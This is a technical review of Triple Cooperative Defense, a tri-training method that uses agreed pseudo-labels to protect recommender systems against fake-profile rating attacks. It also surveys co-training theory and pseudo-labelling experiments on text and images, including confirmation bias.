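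The other reason is meant to explain why the labels should differ. Attackers find it hard to learn how real users rate, so fake profiles deviate from the real data, and Wang, Lian and colleagues expect the models to learn from them unstably. The models would then agree mostly on patterns that come from real users. This may hold for the ratings that fake accounts give to other films, but it is less convincing for the target item, where 28 fake ratings of 5 are more consistent than four real ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 5. The experiments measure the final recommendations and don't check how often the models agree on wrong scores for target items.

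Wang, Wu and colleagues raise a similar doubt themselves. On FilmTrust, the defence was weaker against AUSH, an attack that imitates real accounts with a generative network, when the models used only a small share of the labels. The researchers suspect that AUSH imitates real users closely enough for some false labels to end up among the agreed ones, and that a larger number of correct labels gradually outweighs them.

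The extra labels also make training slower. On MovieLens-100K, again with half the empty cells labelled, each model trains on about 8.4 times as many entries per epoch as an undefended recommender, and the three together train on about 25 times as many. On MovieLens-1M, using a random 20% of the agreed labels reduces the combined figure to about 9 times. Training also requires comparing the models' predictions for all 21.4 million empty cells in that dataset three times per epoch. Wang, Lian and colleagues call the delay from training three models tolerable.

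### One poisoned table for three models

The shared table is the design's main weakness. Wang, Lian and colleagues accept that, in theory, each model should get a different subset of the data so that the models differ. They decided against this because each user has their own vector, which would stay untrained in any model whose subset had none of that user's ratings. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, since all its parameters learn from every image.

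The objection is weaker for these datasets because every user in MovieLens-100K has rated at least 20 films, according to GroupLens' *ml 100k README*. A bootstrap sample, as in tri-training, leaves out any given rating with a probability of about 37%, so the chance that it leaves out all 20 is about two in a billion. A user with 20 ratings would keep 12 or 13 different ones on average. That is still a real loss. Wang, Lian and colleagues removed FilmTrust users with fewer than 15 ratings because such users harm the recommender. Rare films would be affected more, since a film with a single rating would be missing from 37% of the samples.

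Bootstrap samples would make the models more diverse, but each sample would still contain, on average, the same 2.9% of fake ratings. Keeping the fakes away from some of the models requires dividing the users among them, as some other defences do.

Wang, Lian and colleagues rely on the different pseudo-labels, rather than separate samples, to keep the models different. This is doubtful, because the pseudo-labels for two models differ only where the models already disagree, and in those cells each label pulls the model that disagrees towards the other two. Saito expected his two labelling models to become more alike as they trained on the same labels. Ruder and Plank, who call diversity the most important condition for tri-training, added a penalty to one of their systems to stop two of its models from relying on the same features, but Triple Cooperative Defense has no comparable measure.

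The random starting values of the vectors do create some diversity. Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, trained ten copies of each of three matrix factorisation methods, changing only the random seed. They compared the top-10 lists that two copies gave the same user, measuring overlap as the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On MovieLens-1M the overlap was 0.60 to 0.78, depending on the method, so the lists shared roughly seven to nine films out of ten. On BookCrossing, a dataset of book ratings, it was 0.05 to 0.28. The learned vectors varied most for unpopular items.

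This seems to conflict with Coscrato and Bridge, who found that models with different starting values differed least in their predicted ratings for items with few ratings, but the two studies measured different things. Two models can have quite different vectors for a rare film and still predict almost the same rating. A top-10 list can also change because one film moves from 4.31 to 4.29, which makes no difference after rounding. Models can therefore recommend different films while agreeing on most rounded scores, which are the only scores the defence uses.

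### Labels for the target item

The models that label the target item have already trained on the fake ratings. In the earlier example, a film had honest ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and 28 fake ratings raised its average from 3.0 to 4.75. If each model predicts the average, any two models agree on 5, and all 939 real users who haven't rated the film receive a pseudo-label of 5. The defence therefore adds 939 ratings of 5 to the 28 fake ones. This raises the average to 4.99, so the next epoch produces the same labels.

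Now suppose pre-training stops before the models have learned much from the fake ratings, and they still predict about 3 for this film. All 939 labels are then 3s, and the column's average is 3.06, even with the 28 fakes. That rounds to 3, so the labels now keep the film's score near 3 in every later epoch. The starting data are the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on what the models predict when labelling begins.

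This is only a sketch, because real recommenders take users' tastes into account, but it suggests why short pre-training may matter. In the published tests, the defence mostly kept target items out of users' top 50, so the first outcome is evidently not the usual one. The second outcome could explain part of that success, though neither version of the work tests this.

Saito's analysis also shows that agreement between models guarantees little about their accuracy. If error is measured as a distance, the third model's error can't exceed the sum of its distance from the first model, the distance between the first and second models, and the second model's own error. Accepting only similar predictions keeps the first two models close on the accepted cells, and training on the labels brings the third model closer to the first. Neither step reduces the second model's own error, and Saito notes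 that the limit becomes loose when that model performs poorly. In the first case above, both distances are close to zero, but the predictions for the real users who dislike the film are wrong by several stars.

The loop also fills in the empty cells of the fake profiles, because D_U contains every unrated pair in the data and the algorithm does not distinguish fake accounts from real ones. The 28 fake accounts have about 1,576 empty cells each, or 44,000 in total. If half of all empty cells receive labels, the attacker's own ratings shrink to about 0.34% of the training set, but the fake accounts' ratings and pseudo-labels together make up 2.9% of it, the same share the accounts had before the defence.

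It is unclear whether pseudo-labelling the fake accounts helps the attacker. The new labels come from the models, and they reduce the fake 5 for film T to one entry among about 900 in its row. But they also give each fake account a full set of plausible tastes, which could tie that 5 more firmly to the real users whose tastes the account copies. Wang, Lian and colleagues describe their scheme as a general framework that can work alongside other defences, and a detector of fake profiles would be easy to add. The loop could skip the empty cells of accounts the detector flags, and a real person flagged by mistake would lose only the pseudo-labels, not the ratings they had entered.

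## What the theory proves about agreement and error

Wang, Wu and colleagues base the agreement rule on what they call prior knowledge, that ratings on which most models agree are more credible, but they don't prove it. Other researchers have proved several results that connect agreement with accuracy, but each depends on an assumption about how the models' errors are related. Most concern classifiers that choose between two classes.

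Suppose two such classifiers are each wrong on 20% of examples. Both classes are equally common, and each classifier is wrong equally often on both. The table shows what happens when their errors overlap to different degrees. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means both classifiers are wrong on exactly the same examples.

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
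|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Agree | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Disagree | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| Agreed labels that are wrong | 5.9% | 14.3% | 20% |

Each classifier's accuracy is the same in all three columns, but their agreed labels become less reliable as the two agree more often. Even when their errors are independent, 5.9% of agreed labels are wrong, compared with less than 2% in the earlier example with a five-point scale. The rate is higher here because two wrong answers always match when there are only two classes.

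### Independent views make errors random

Blum and Mitchell proved the first result, for co-training with two views. They assumed that each view alone is enough to determine every label, and that the views are independent given the label. For instance, if we already know that a page is a course home page, knowing the words on it doesn't help predict the words in links pointing to it.

Under these assumptions, the task can be learned to any desired accuracy from a weak predictor on one view and enough unlabelled data. The predictor must label a non-negligible share of examples positive, and those examples must be noticeably more likely to be truly positive than examples overall. The rule for the other view must also be learnable when a random share of the labels are wrong.

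The proof treats the weak predictor as a source of noisy labels. In Blum and Mitchell's data, 22% of pages were course pages. Suppose the word "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages, and 60% of the pages with that word are course pages. A predictor that labels every page containing the word "course" then gives that label to 27% of course pages and 5% of other pages. It is wrong about most course pages, but under independence its mistakes within each class are unrelated to the link text. Among pages with any given link text, about 27% of the course pages and 5% of the others get the label "course". Given enough pages, a classifier that uses only link text can learn to separate the two classes. Blum and Mitchell showed that this works whenever the error rates for the two classes add up to less than 100%, and here they add up to 78%.

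In the 20% example the two rates add up to 40%. If the classifiers used independent views, the second could train on the first one's labels alone and bring its error close to zero without an agreement rule. A 20% error rate does no lasting harm if the errors are random with respect to the second classifier's view, meaning they are spread evenly over everything it can distinguish.

Blum and Mitchell remarked that the strength of their theorem could be read as a reason to doubt its main assumption, that the views are independent given the label. Under that assumption, the unlabelled data rule out all but four answers: the correct labelling, its reverse, "everything is positive" and "everything is negative". A slight hint is then enough to identify the correct one. Blum and Mitchell had at first found the assumption somewhat plausible, because different people write a web page and the links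 to it.

### Disagreement as a bound on error

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester's *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001) keeps that theorem's independence assumption and adds a way to bound the error from data. The bound uses only the rate at which two classifiers disagree on unlabelled examples, and it works for any number of classes.

Take all the examples that the second classifier puts in some class, and let D be the share of them that the first classifier puts elsewhere. With a very large sample, the first classifier's error on that class is at most D/(1 − 2D), provided D is below one half. With a finite sample, D is replaced by D + s, where s is a margin for sampling error:

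s = √[((b₁ + b₂) ln 2 + ln(2k/δ)) / 2n]

Here b₁ and b₂ are the lengths in bits of the two classifiers' rules, k is the number of classes, n is the number of unlabelled examples in the comparison, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For two rules of 100 bits each, two classes, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.7 percentage points.

The proof uses an idea from information theory. If the views are connected only through the label, one classifier's output can give information about the other's only by giving information about the label. Two classifiers that agree often must therefore both give a lot of information about the label. They could still have the class names swapped, so the theorem identifies the classes only up to a relabelling, and matching names to classes requires a few labelled examples.

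The bound is tight for accurate classifiers but loosens as their error rates rise. Two classifiers with independent errors and error rates of 1% disagree on 2% of examples, and the bound is 2.1%. With error rates of 5%, they disagree on 9.5% and the bound is 11.7%. In the 20% example, D is 32% and the bound is 89%, which is too loose to be useful. Also assuming that the two error rates are equal gives a better result. The disagreement is then 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate, and solving for e when the disagreement is 32% gives exactly 20%.

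Both calculations fail when the errors are correlated. Suppose each classifier is wrong 20% of the time. At an error correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 16% of examples, and solving the same equation gives an error of 8.8%. If the errors are identical, the equation gives an error of zero. At a correlation of 0.8, the classifiers disagree on 6.4% of examples, and the bound of Dasgupta and colleagues becomes 7.3%. Dasgupta and colleagues wrote that the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice, and suggested that future work should allow a small amount of shared information beyond the label.

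Du, Ling and Zhou tried to test the independence assumption in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?* (2010). Within each class, they predicted every feature of one view from the other view and measured how far this beat always guessing the most common value. They tested sufficiency by measuring how accurately each view alone predicts the class. On Blum and Mitchell's web pages, the gain over guessing was 15 percentage points and the shortfall from perfect accuracy was 12 points, both fairly small.

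Du and colleagues then split the features of 30 other datasets at random, 20 times each. Co-training helped in every split where the shortfall was below 8 points and the gain below 22, but all those splits came from two of the datasets. The measurements also used the full set of labels. The researchers found the assumptions difficult to verify with the small labelled sets for which co-training is intended.

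### Expansion, a weaker condition

Independence is more than co-training needs. Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), proved that it can succeed under a much weaker condition, at the price of a stronger assumption about the classifiers. Their condition concerns the positive examples, such as course pages. At any point, each classifier is confident about some of them. Expansion requires that

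P(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε × min[P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)]

for some ε above zero and for any pair of confident sets. If both classifiers are confident about 20% of the positives and neither is confident about 70%, then exactly one is confident about the other 10%, which satisfies the condition for any ε up to 0.5. Those 10% are what drives the method, because there one classifier can supply a label that the other lacks. Without such examples, co-training would stall.

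Suppose the course pages form clusters by their wording, and the links to them also form clusters. Independence would require every page cluster to pair with all the link clusters in the same proportions. Expansion can hold even if each page cluster pairs with only three link clusters, as long as the connections form a well-linked network. A label given to one page cluster then spreads to its three link clusters, from those to other page clusters, and eventually to the whole class.

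The proof tracks the set of positives about which both classifiers are confident. This set grows by at least a constant factor in each round until it covers half the class, and after that the remainder at least halves every 8/ε rounds (80 rounds when ε = 0.1). One round can be enough under independence, but here many may be necessary, so this theorem fits the repeated loop that people use in practice.

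The stronger assumption is that the classifiers are never "confident but wrong". Balcan and colleagues examined what happens without this assumption, using a rough calculation and simulations instead of a proof. They built networks with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view, and let a small share of the links join clusters of opposite classes. Correct labels spread exponentially from the starting set, and wrong labels did too after a delay.

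Accuracy therefore rose at first and later fell. When the two classes are equally common, accuracy peaks when the share of positives labelled correctly and the share of negatives labelled positive add up to 100%. If those shares are 90% and 10%, accuracy is 90%, and after that wrong positive labels are added faster than correct ones. Accuracy eventually fell even when only one link in a thousand was wrong.

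Triple Cooperative Defense is less exposed to this kind of spread because it discards its pseudo-labels after every epoch and keeps the recorded ratings in the training set. But it cannot detect a turning point either.

### Improvement needs disagreement

The results so far rely on two views, and a ratings table has only one. Wang and Zhou analysed a process that needs no views. Two classifiers train on the same l correct labels, with different learning algorithms, for example. Each then labels u randomly chosen examples for the other, and both train again. After the first round, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error of the first classifier is at most

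e₁√(1 + u/l) − (u/l)(d − e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the original error rates and d is the rate at which the retrained first classifier disagrees with the original second one. The number of correct labels l must be large enough for the original error rates, and the true rule must be among those that each algorithm can learn.

The term d − e₂ estimates how much useful information the second classifier supplies. The disagreement rate d measures how much of its labelling is new to the first classifier, and subtracting its error rate e₂ allows for the labels that are wrong. The proof compares a bad classifier with the true rule. The true rule conflicts with the pseudo-labels only where they are wrong, at rate e₂, while the bad classifier conflicts with them at rate d and also conflicts with the correct labels. If the gap is large compared with sampling error, training that minimises conflicts won't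 select the bad classifier.

Because √(1 + u/l) is at most 1 + u/2l, the bound falls below e₁ whenever d exceeds e₂ + e₁/2. The same argument gives a threshold of e₁ + e₂/2 for the other classifier. Wang and Zhou also proved that retraining cannot increase the expected disagreement, since a classifier fitted to the other's labels disagrees with them no more than before. For both guarantees to hold, the initial disagreement must therefore exceed max[e₁ + e₂/2, e₂ + e₁/2].

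For two classifiers that are each wrong 20% of the time, this threshold is 30%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of examples, slightly above it. With a correlation of 0.5 they disagree on only 16%, and any correlation above about 0.06 puts them below the threshold. If each classifier receives as many pseudo-labels as it has correct labels, the bound on the first round's error is at best 16.3% with independent errors, 32.3% with a correlation of 0.5 and 48.3% with identical errors. Even classifiers with independent errors exceed the threshold for their error rate only if they are wrong less than 25% of the time.

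The theorem gives a sufficient condition for improvement, so a pair below the threshold may still improve. For a gain to be certain, the disagreement must be above the threshold at the start and stay above it after retraining. In the independent case, the disagreement starts only two percentage points above the threshold. Wang and Zhou's separate theorem for independent views assumes error rates of at most one in six, so it doesn't cover the 20% example.

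The gains also stop as the classifiers label more data for each other. Their error rates and their disagreement level off, and Wang and Zhou expect the disagreement to approach zero. The process then becomes self-training, and continuing it risks making the classifiers worse. Earlier researchers had seen this in language processing.

The link between disagreement and improvement also applies to the agreement rule, although the theorem assumes random selection. An agreed label gives the third model new information only when that model predicted a different label. Suppose there are two classes and all pairs of models disagree equally often. Whenever the three models are not unanimous, exactly one differs from the other two. Each model is therefore the odd one out half as often as any two models disagree. This happens on 16% of examples if errors are independent, 8% if their correlation is 0.5,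 and none if they are identical. With independent errors, the agreed label corrects the third model on 12.8% of examples and misleads it on 3.2%.

### Tri-training's noise condition

Tri-training includes a safeguard against bad labels, which Zhou and Li derived from a result by Angluin and Laird about learning from noisy data. If a random share η of m labels are wrong, the guaranteed error falls as m(1 − 2η)² grows. That quantity works like an effective number of clean labels. Wrong labels reduce it, but enough additional labels can make up for them.

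Suppose a classifier has 1,000 correct labels and receives 3,000 agreed ones, of which 5.9% are wrong. About 176 of the 4,000 labels are then wrong, so η is 4.4% and the set is worth about 3,300 clean labels. Tri-training accepts a new round of pseudo-labels only if it improves on the previous one. In practice, the number of pseudo-labels must rise while the estimated number of wrong ones falls:

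(estimated error now) × (labels now) < (estimated error before) × (labels before)

If the pair's estimated error drops from 5.9% to 5%, the third classifier may take up to about 3,500 labels in the next round, because 5% of 3,500 is about 176. The algorithm removes any extra labels at random. If the estimated error doesn't drop, the classifier isn't updated, and training stops once none of the three classifiers is updated.

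The error estimate assumes that the unlabelled examples resemble the labelled ones. The classifiers also trained on those labelled examples, so the estimate can be too low. Wagner and Foster (2021) report in *Revisiting Tri-training of Dependency Parsers* that Guo and Li (2012) found problems with both the estimate and the update rule. Guo and Li's two modified versions improved performance in 19 and 29 of 33 test cases.

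The condition also depends on how many labels are wrong but not on which ones. If all three classifiers are identical and wrong 20% of the time, 3,000 agreed labels contain 600 errors. Under the formula, the combined set is equivalent to about 2,000 clean labels, twice the original 1,000, even though the third classifier would learn nothing from the agreed labels. Angluin and Laird's result assumes that errors are random, but errors that the learner shares are not random.

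Triple Cooperative Defense has no such condition, so a model goes on receiving labels even if the pair that produces them is getting worse.

Adding the condition would not help much against an attacker, because false labels can lower the estimated error rate. In the 20% example with independent errors, the classifiers agree on 680 of 1,000 labelled examples and are both wrong on 40 of those, so the estimated error rate when they agree is 5.9%. If an attacker adds 30 examples with false labels and both classifiers learn to reproduce them, the classifiers agree on 710 examples and still appear to be wrong on only 40, so the estimate falls to 5.6%.

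The effect is larger for a single film. The film in the earlier example had honest ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 5 and 28 fake ratings of 5. If two recommenders both predict a 5, they match 29 of the 32 recorded ratings, an apparent error of 9%. If they both predict a 2, they match only one rating, an apparent error of 97%. But either prediction is right for one of the four honest users.

### Disagreement between training runs

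Neural networks seem to avoid the need for independent views. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that two trained networks with the same design disagree on unlabelled test data at a rate nearly equal to their error rate. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual method for training neural networks. The table gives averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

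| What differs between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting values | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting values only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The setup in the third row is closest to Triple Cooperative Defense, whose models train on the same table and at first differ only in their starting values. The match in that row was slightly worse but still close. This surprised the researchers, who had expected networks trained on the same images to disagree much less.

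Jiang and colleagues explained the match between disagreement and error by calibration. A very large ensemble of trained networks is calibrated if, among all images for which a share q of the networks choose a class, that class is correct for a share q. When there are two classes, two random networks disagree with probability 2q(1 − q) on the images for which a share q of the networks choose the first class. By calibration, the first class is correct for a share q of these images, and on those a random network errs with probability 1 − q. On the remaining share 1 − q, it errs with probability q. The average error is also 2q(1 − q), so the two rates are equal in every such group and therefore overall. Jiang and colleagues also proved that if calibration is imperfect, the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a measure of the miscalibration. In practice that limit was loose. For networks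 with different starting values, it was 9.8 percentage points, while the actual gap was 3.0.

A disagreement rate equal to the error rate is a sign of correlated errors. With two classes, two classifiers that each have 20% error must both be wrong on 10% of examples, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.375. They then agree on 80% of examples, and 12.5% of the agreed labels are wrong, about twice the share under independence. Such a pair also misses Wang and Zhou's threshold, since a disagreement of e is below 1.5e. When disagreement equals error, the error can therefore be measured without labels, but the models can learn less from each other.

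The equality holds over whole datasets but need not hold for individual examples. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier found many examples on which networks disagree more often than they are wrong, and many on which they are wrong more often than they disagree, with the two groups cancelling out. An agreement rule picks labels example by example, so it benefits only from the first group and takes in errors from the second. Coscrato and Bridge's finding on the spread between recommenders suggests the same for matrix factorisation.

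Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that the ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought one could probably assume calibration when the new data resemble the training data. In their tests with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, networks pretrained on a large image collection kept the approximate equality between disagreement and error for most changes of style, but the exceptions included photographs to sketches.

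### Where the attacker breaks the assumptions

Each of these results rests on an assumption that fake ratings can violate, because the three recommenders in the defence learn from the same fakes:

| Result | What it assumes | What fake ratings do |
|---|---|---|
| Blum and Mitchell | One model's errors look random to the other | Both models' errors fall on the target item |
| Dasgupta and colleagues | Only the true label connects the models | The fakes are a second connection |
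| Balcan and colleagues | Confident predictions are never wrong | Many identical fakes support a wrong score |
| Wang and Zhou | The initial labels are correct | Some recorded ratings are false |
| Zhou and Li | Recorded labels reveal the pair's error | Matching a fake counts as being right |
| Jiang and colleagues | Models are right as often as they agree | All models may predict 5 for a film that most people dislike |

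An attacker puts the same false score on the same item again and again, so more data of the same kind would not average out the false labels in the fourth row. Random errors would matter little, since by Angluin and Laird's formula, a random error rate of 2.9%, the share of fake ratings in the MovieLens-100K experiments, would require only about 13% more data for the same guarantee.

Such an attack changes the overall figures little, as the example of two classifiers with the 20% figure illustrates. Their errors are independent. Suppose an attacker makes both classifiers wrong on ten chosen examples out of 1,000 unlabelled ones and leaves the other 990 alone.

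| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Error of each classifier | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| Disagreement | 32.0% | 31.7% |
| Wang and Zhou's threshold | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Error calculated from disagreement | 20.0% | 19.7% |
| Agreed labels that are wrong, all examples | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Agreed labels that are wrong, chosen examples | 5.9% | 100% |

The disagreement is still above the threshold, and the error calculated from it has fallen slightly, but the real error has risen. Every agreed label is wrong on the ten examples the attacker targets. The theorems bound the average error over all examples, but a push attack needs to change the predictions for only a few items. The proofs would therefore not protect a particular film even if the assumptions held almost everywhere in the table.

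## Experiments without an attacker: gains and confirmation bias

When nobody is attacking and honest labels are scarce, training on other models' labels usually helps. The gain ranges from eliminating half of all errors to improving accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point. The same experiments show how a wrong label can become entrenched even when nobody planted it.

Blum and Mitchell's web-page test showed one of the larger gains. Co-training made about 13 mistakes on the test pages, compared with about 29 for the same kind of classifier trained on the 12 labelled pages alone. Blum and Mitchell did not test self-training, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from having two views and how much from using pseudo-labels at all.

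They also found that the classifiers did better when they chose pages from a small random pool than from the whole unlabelled collection. They suggest that a small pool forces the classifiers to accept more typical pages, whereas the whole collection lets each classifier keep picking the pages it labels most confidently.

### Tri-training on text

Ruder and Plank compared self-training and tri-training on two tasks in *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift*. In the first, a model learned from 2,000 labelled Amazon reviews of one type of product, such as books, and 2,000 unlabelled reviews of another, such as kitchen goods. It then had to decide whether reviews of the second type were positive or negative. In the second task, a model tagged words as nouns, verbs and so on in emails, blogs and other web text, with labelled sentences only from the *Wall Street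 Journal*. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training method | Reviews | Word tagging, 10% of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 76.14% | 89.14% |
| Self-training | 77.35% | 89.09% |
| Tri-training | 79.05% | 89.56% |
| Tri-training with disagreement | 77.58% | 89.70% |

The last row shows the variant that keeps an agreed label only if the third model predicted a different label. With all 30,060 labelled sentences, tri-training raised tagging accuracy from 90.80% to 91.16%. Part of these gains may come from voting rather than pseudo-labels, because tri-training ends with a vote among three models and the baseline is a single model.

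Agreement filtered out very little in the review task. Tri-training added 1,800 to 1,950 of the 2,000 unlabelled reviews in every epoch, so two models agreed on 90% to 98% of them. If each model was wrong on about 21% of reviews and their errors were independent, they would have agreed on only 67%. At the agreement rates that Ruder and Plank observed, 18% to 20% of the agreed labels must have been wrong, which is only slightly below a single model's 21%.

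The tagging results show which errors the agreement check misses. Some words in the web text needed a tag they never had in the training data, such as a word that appeared only as a noun in the newspaper text but as a verb in an email. The baseline tagged 11% to 25% of these words correctly, depending on the type of text, and tri-training did worse in all five types. Three models trained only on examples of a word as a noun will all tag it as a noun, and each is then trained on that shared label. On entirely new words, tri-training beat the baseline in three of the five types.

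Bhalgat, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher-Student Learning Paradigm for Tri-training*, took 6,000 labelled sentences from a sentiment analysis competition, hid 60% to 90% of the labels, and checked each pseudo-label against the hidden one. With support vector machines for both methods, 68% to 71% of the pseudo-labels from self-training were right, compared with 72% to 76% of those from tri-training. Agreement therefore helped, but about a quarter of the agreed labels were still wrong.

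Their own rule was stricter. It required two models to agree with high confidence while the third had low confidence, and 85% to 89% of the resulting pseudo-labels were correct. The final score rose less, from 0.505 to 0.523 with 40% of the labels, while a support vector machine trained on every label scored 0.585. They also tried the error condition from Zhou and Li's tri-training, but dropped it because it accepted few pseudo-labels and stopped training after a few rounds.

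### Pretrained language models

These text experiments date from a time when most systems learned a language task largely from that task's own labels. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of unlabelled text, has since become the usual way to use unlabelled data. Wagner and Foster compared the two approaches on dependency parsing, which means finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. They used about 20,000 labelled words in each of four languages. The scores are the percentage of words attached to the right word with the right relation.

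| Language | Labels only | With tri-training | Pretrained word vectors | Pretrained vectors and tri-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.6 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| Hungarian | 77.6 | 79.2 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| Uyghur | 66.0 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| Vietnamese | 61.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 | 66.8 |

Tri-training alone added 1.3 to 2.7 points, and pretrained vectors alone added 3.8 to 7.4. Tri-training added another 0.6 to 1.2 points on top of the pretrained vectors. This is stronger evidence for pseudo-labels than in the earlier studies, because the baseline was also a combination of three parsers, chosen from as many candidates as the tri-trained one. A typical run took three days on one graphics processor, and the whole study took about 2,500 processor-days.

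Two parsers had to agree on every detail of a sentence's parse before the third could learn from it. A sentence can be parsed wrongly in many ways, so two parsers seldom reach the same wrong parse by chance. However, parsers rarely agreed on long sentences in early trials, so Wagner and Foster left out sentences of more than 40 words. They warn that the agreement requirement changes the mix of sentence lengths and may introduce other biases.

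Tri-training can also fail to help on top of pretrained vectors. Kesgin and Amasyali (2024), in *Investigating Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Text Datasets*, used vectors from a Turkish language model on four datasets of about 1,000 texts each. With labels for 5% of the training texts, tri-training with disagreement raised accuracy on news topics from 87.0% to 90.8%, compared with 95.1% when every text was labelled. On film reviews, sarcasm and hate speech, no method gained more than two points, and ordinary tri-training lost almost one point on hate speech. They scored each model by its best test accuracy during training, which inflates the results for all the methods.

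### Images

*Tri-net for Semi-Supervised Deep Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applies tri-training to image recognition. Tri-net is one neural network whose first layers feed three separate modules. Two modules can label an image for the third if they agree, their average confidence exceeds a threshold, and the label is stable. To test stability, tri-net predicts the label nine times with random parts of the network switched off, and discards the label if more than three predictions differ from it.

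On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, Tri-net's error was 8.45%, against 9.22% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, one earlier method did slightly better, with 3.55% against Tri-net's 3.71%. Much of Tri-net's design is meant to keep its three modules different. They have different structures, and random noise in the labels gives each a slightly different initial training set. When Chen and colleagues gave all three the same structure, the CIFAR-10 error rose to 9.05%.

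*TRiCo* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) has since surpassed both results, reporting 96.3% accuracy (3.7% error) on the same benchmark. It trains two small classifiers on features from two large image models that others had pretrained in different ways. Each classifier labels images for the other, as in co-training, but the two need not agree. Another component uses held-out labelled images to adjust how strictly the system filters pseudo-labels.

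Most of TRiCo's accuracy appears to come from the pretrained features. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with labels for 1% of the images, the results were as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One classification layer on pretrained features | 78.1% |
| Plain co-training on pretrained features | 80.1% |
| TRiCo | 81.2% |
| REACT, a larger pretrained model | 81.6% |

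The two-point gain from co-training is approximate because the first row uses a different pretrained model from the others. He et al. write that TRiCo surpasses REACT with 1% of the labels, but their table shows REACT ahead at 1% and TRiCo ahead at 10% and 25%.

TRiCo's filter uses mutual information, which measures how much the predictions for an image vary over several passes with random parts of the classifier switched off. The value is high if one pass gives "cat" a probability of 1 and the next gives "dog" a probability of 1, but zero if every pass gives both 0.5. A high value should therefore be a reason to reject a label, yet the published algorithm accepts labels whose value is *above* the threshold. Either the inequality is a misprint or the method gains from training on images with inconsistent predictions.

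In the same tests, filtering by confidence did almost as well as filtering by mutual information when the threshold was right. Accepting labels above a confidence of 0.75 gave 95.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.9% for mutual information. A stricter threshold of 0.90 gave 87.5%, below the 91.7% without any filter. A strict filter can leave a model with mostly examples it already handles well.

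### How an early mistake becomes permanent

Confirmation bias is the tendency of a model trained on pseudo-labels to become surer of its own early mistakes. Take a classifier that separates dogs from foxes and an unlabelled photograph of a fox:

1. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, so the photograph enters the training set as a dog.
2. Training fits the label. The probability comes from a raw score z through 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and a training step with a step size of 1 raises z by one minus the current probability. If nothing else affects z, ten such steps raise the probability of "dog" from 0.60 to 0.91.
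3. The same adjustments affect similar photographs, so other foxes of this type also move towards "dog" and receive that label.
4. In the next round, a filter that accepts only predictions above 0.9 lets the photograph through. The same filter would have rejected it at the start.

Only a labelled fox that looks like the one in the photograph would push the other way, and there may be none.

In a recommender that predicts ratings instead of probabilities, rounding can have an effect similar to inflating a probability. Suppose all three models in Triple Cooperative Defense predict 3.6 for a cell whose true rating would be 3. The agreed label is 4, and training on it moves the predictions to, say, 3.9. Before training, lowering the predictions by just over 0.1 would have changed the label to 3, but now it takes more than 0.4. The defence discards the labels after each epoch but keeps the models,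 so the shift remains.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured confirmation bias in a single network. They trained it on the labelled CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs, then gave every unlabelled image the network's own predicted probabilities as its label, and updated these labels after each epoch. Without countermeasures, the network's certainty on the images it got wrong rose sharply during training.

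Arazo and colleagues tested two remedies for confirmation bias. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportions, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% lorry is labelled that way. The network then seldom trains on a wrong label at full strength, and its predictions become less confident. The second remedy sets a minimum number of labelled images in each batch, the group of images used for one update. With 500 labelled images and batches of 100, an average batch contains about one image with a true label. They raised this to 16 by repeating the labelled images. The table shows the error on images held out from training.

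| Training | 500 labelled images | 4,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels without a remedy | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both remedies | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With 500 labels, pseudo-labelling without a remedy probably gave a higher error than training on the labelled images alone. The latter gave an error of 43.64%, though on different test images and with some additional regularisation. Neither remedy was enough by itself, but together they cut the pseudo-labelling error by almost three quarters.

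The remedies did not work for every network. With 500 labels and both remedies, a smaller network of another design had an error of 29.50% because it fitted wrong pseudo-labels and did not learn the true ones well. Randomly switching off parts of the network and varying the colours of the images reduced the error to 10.94%. With only 250 labels, the full method had an error of 9.37% on the original network and about 24% on the two other designs.

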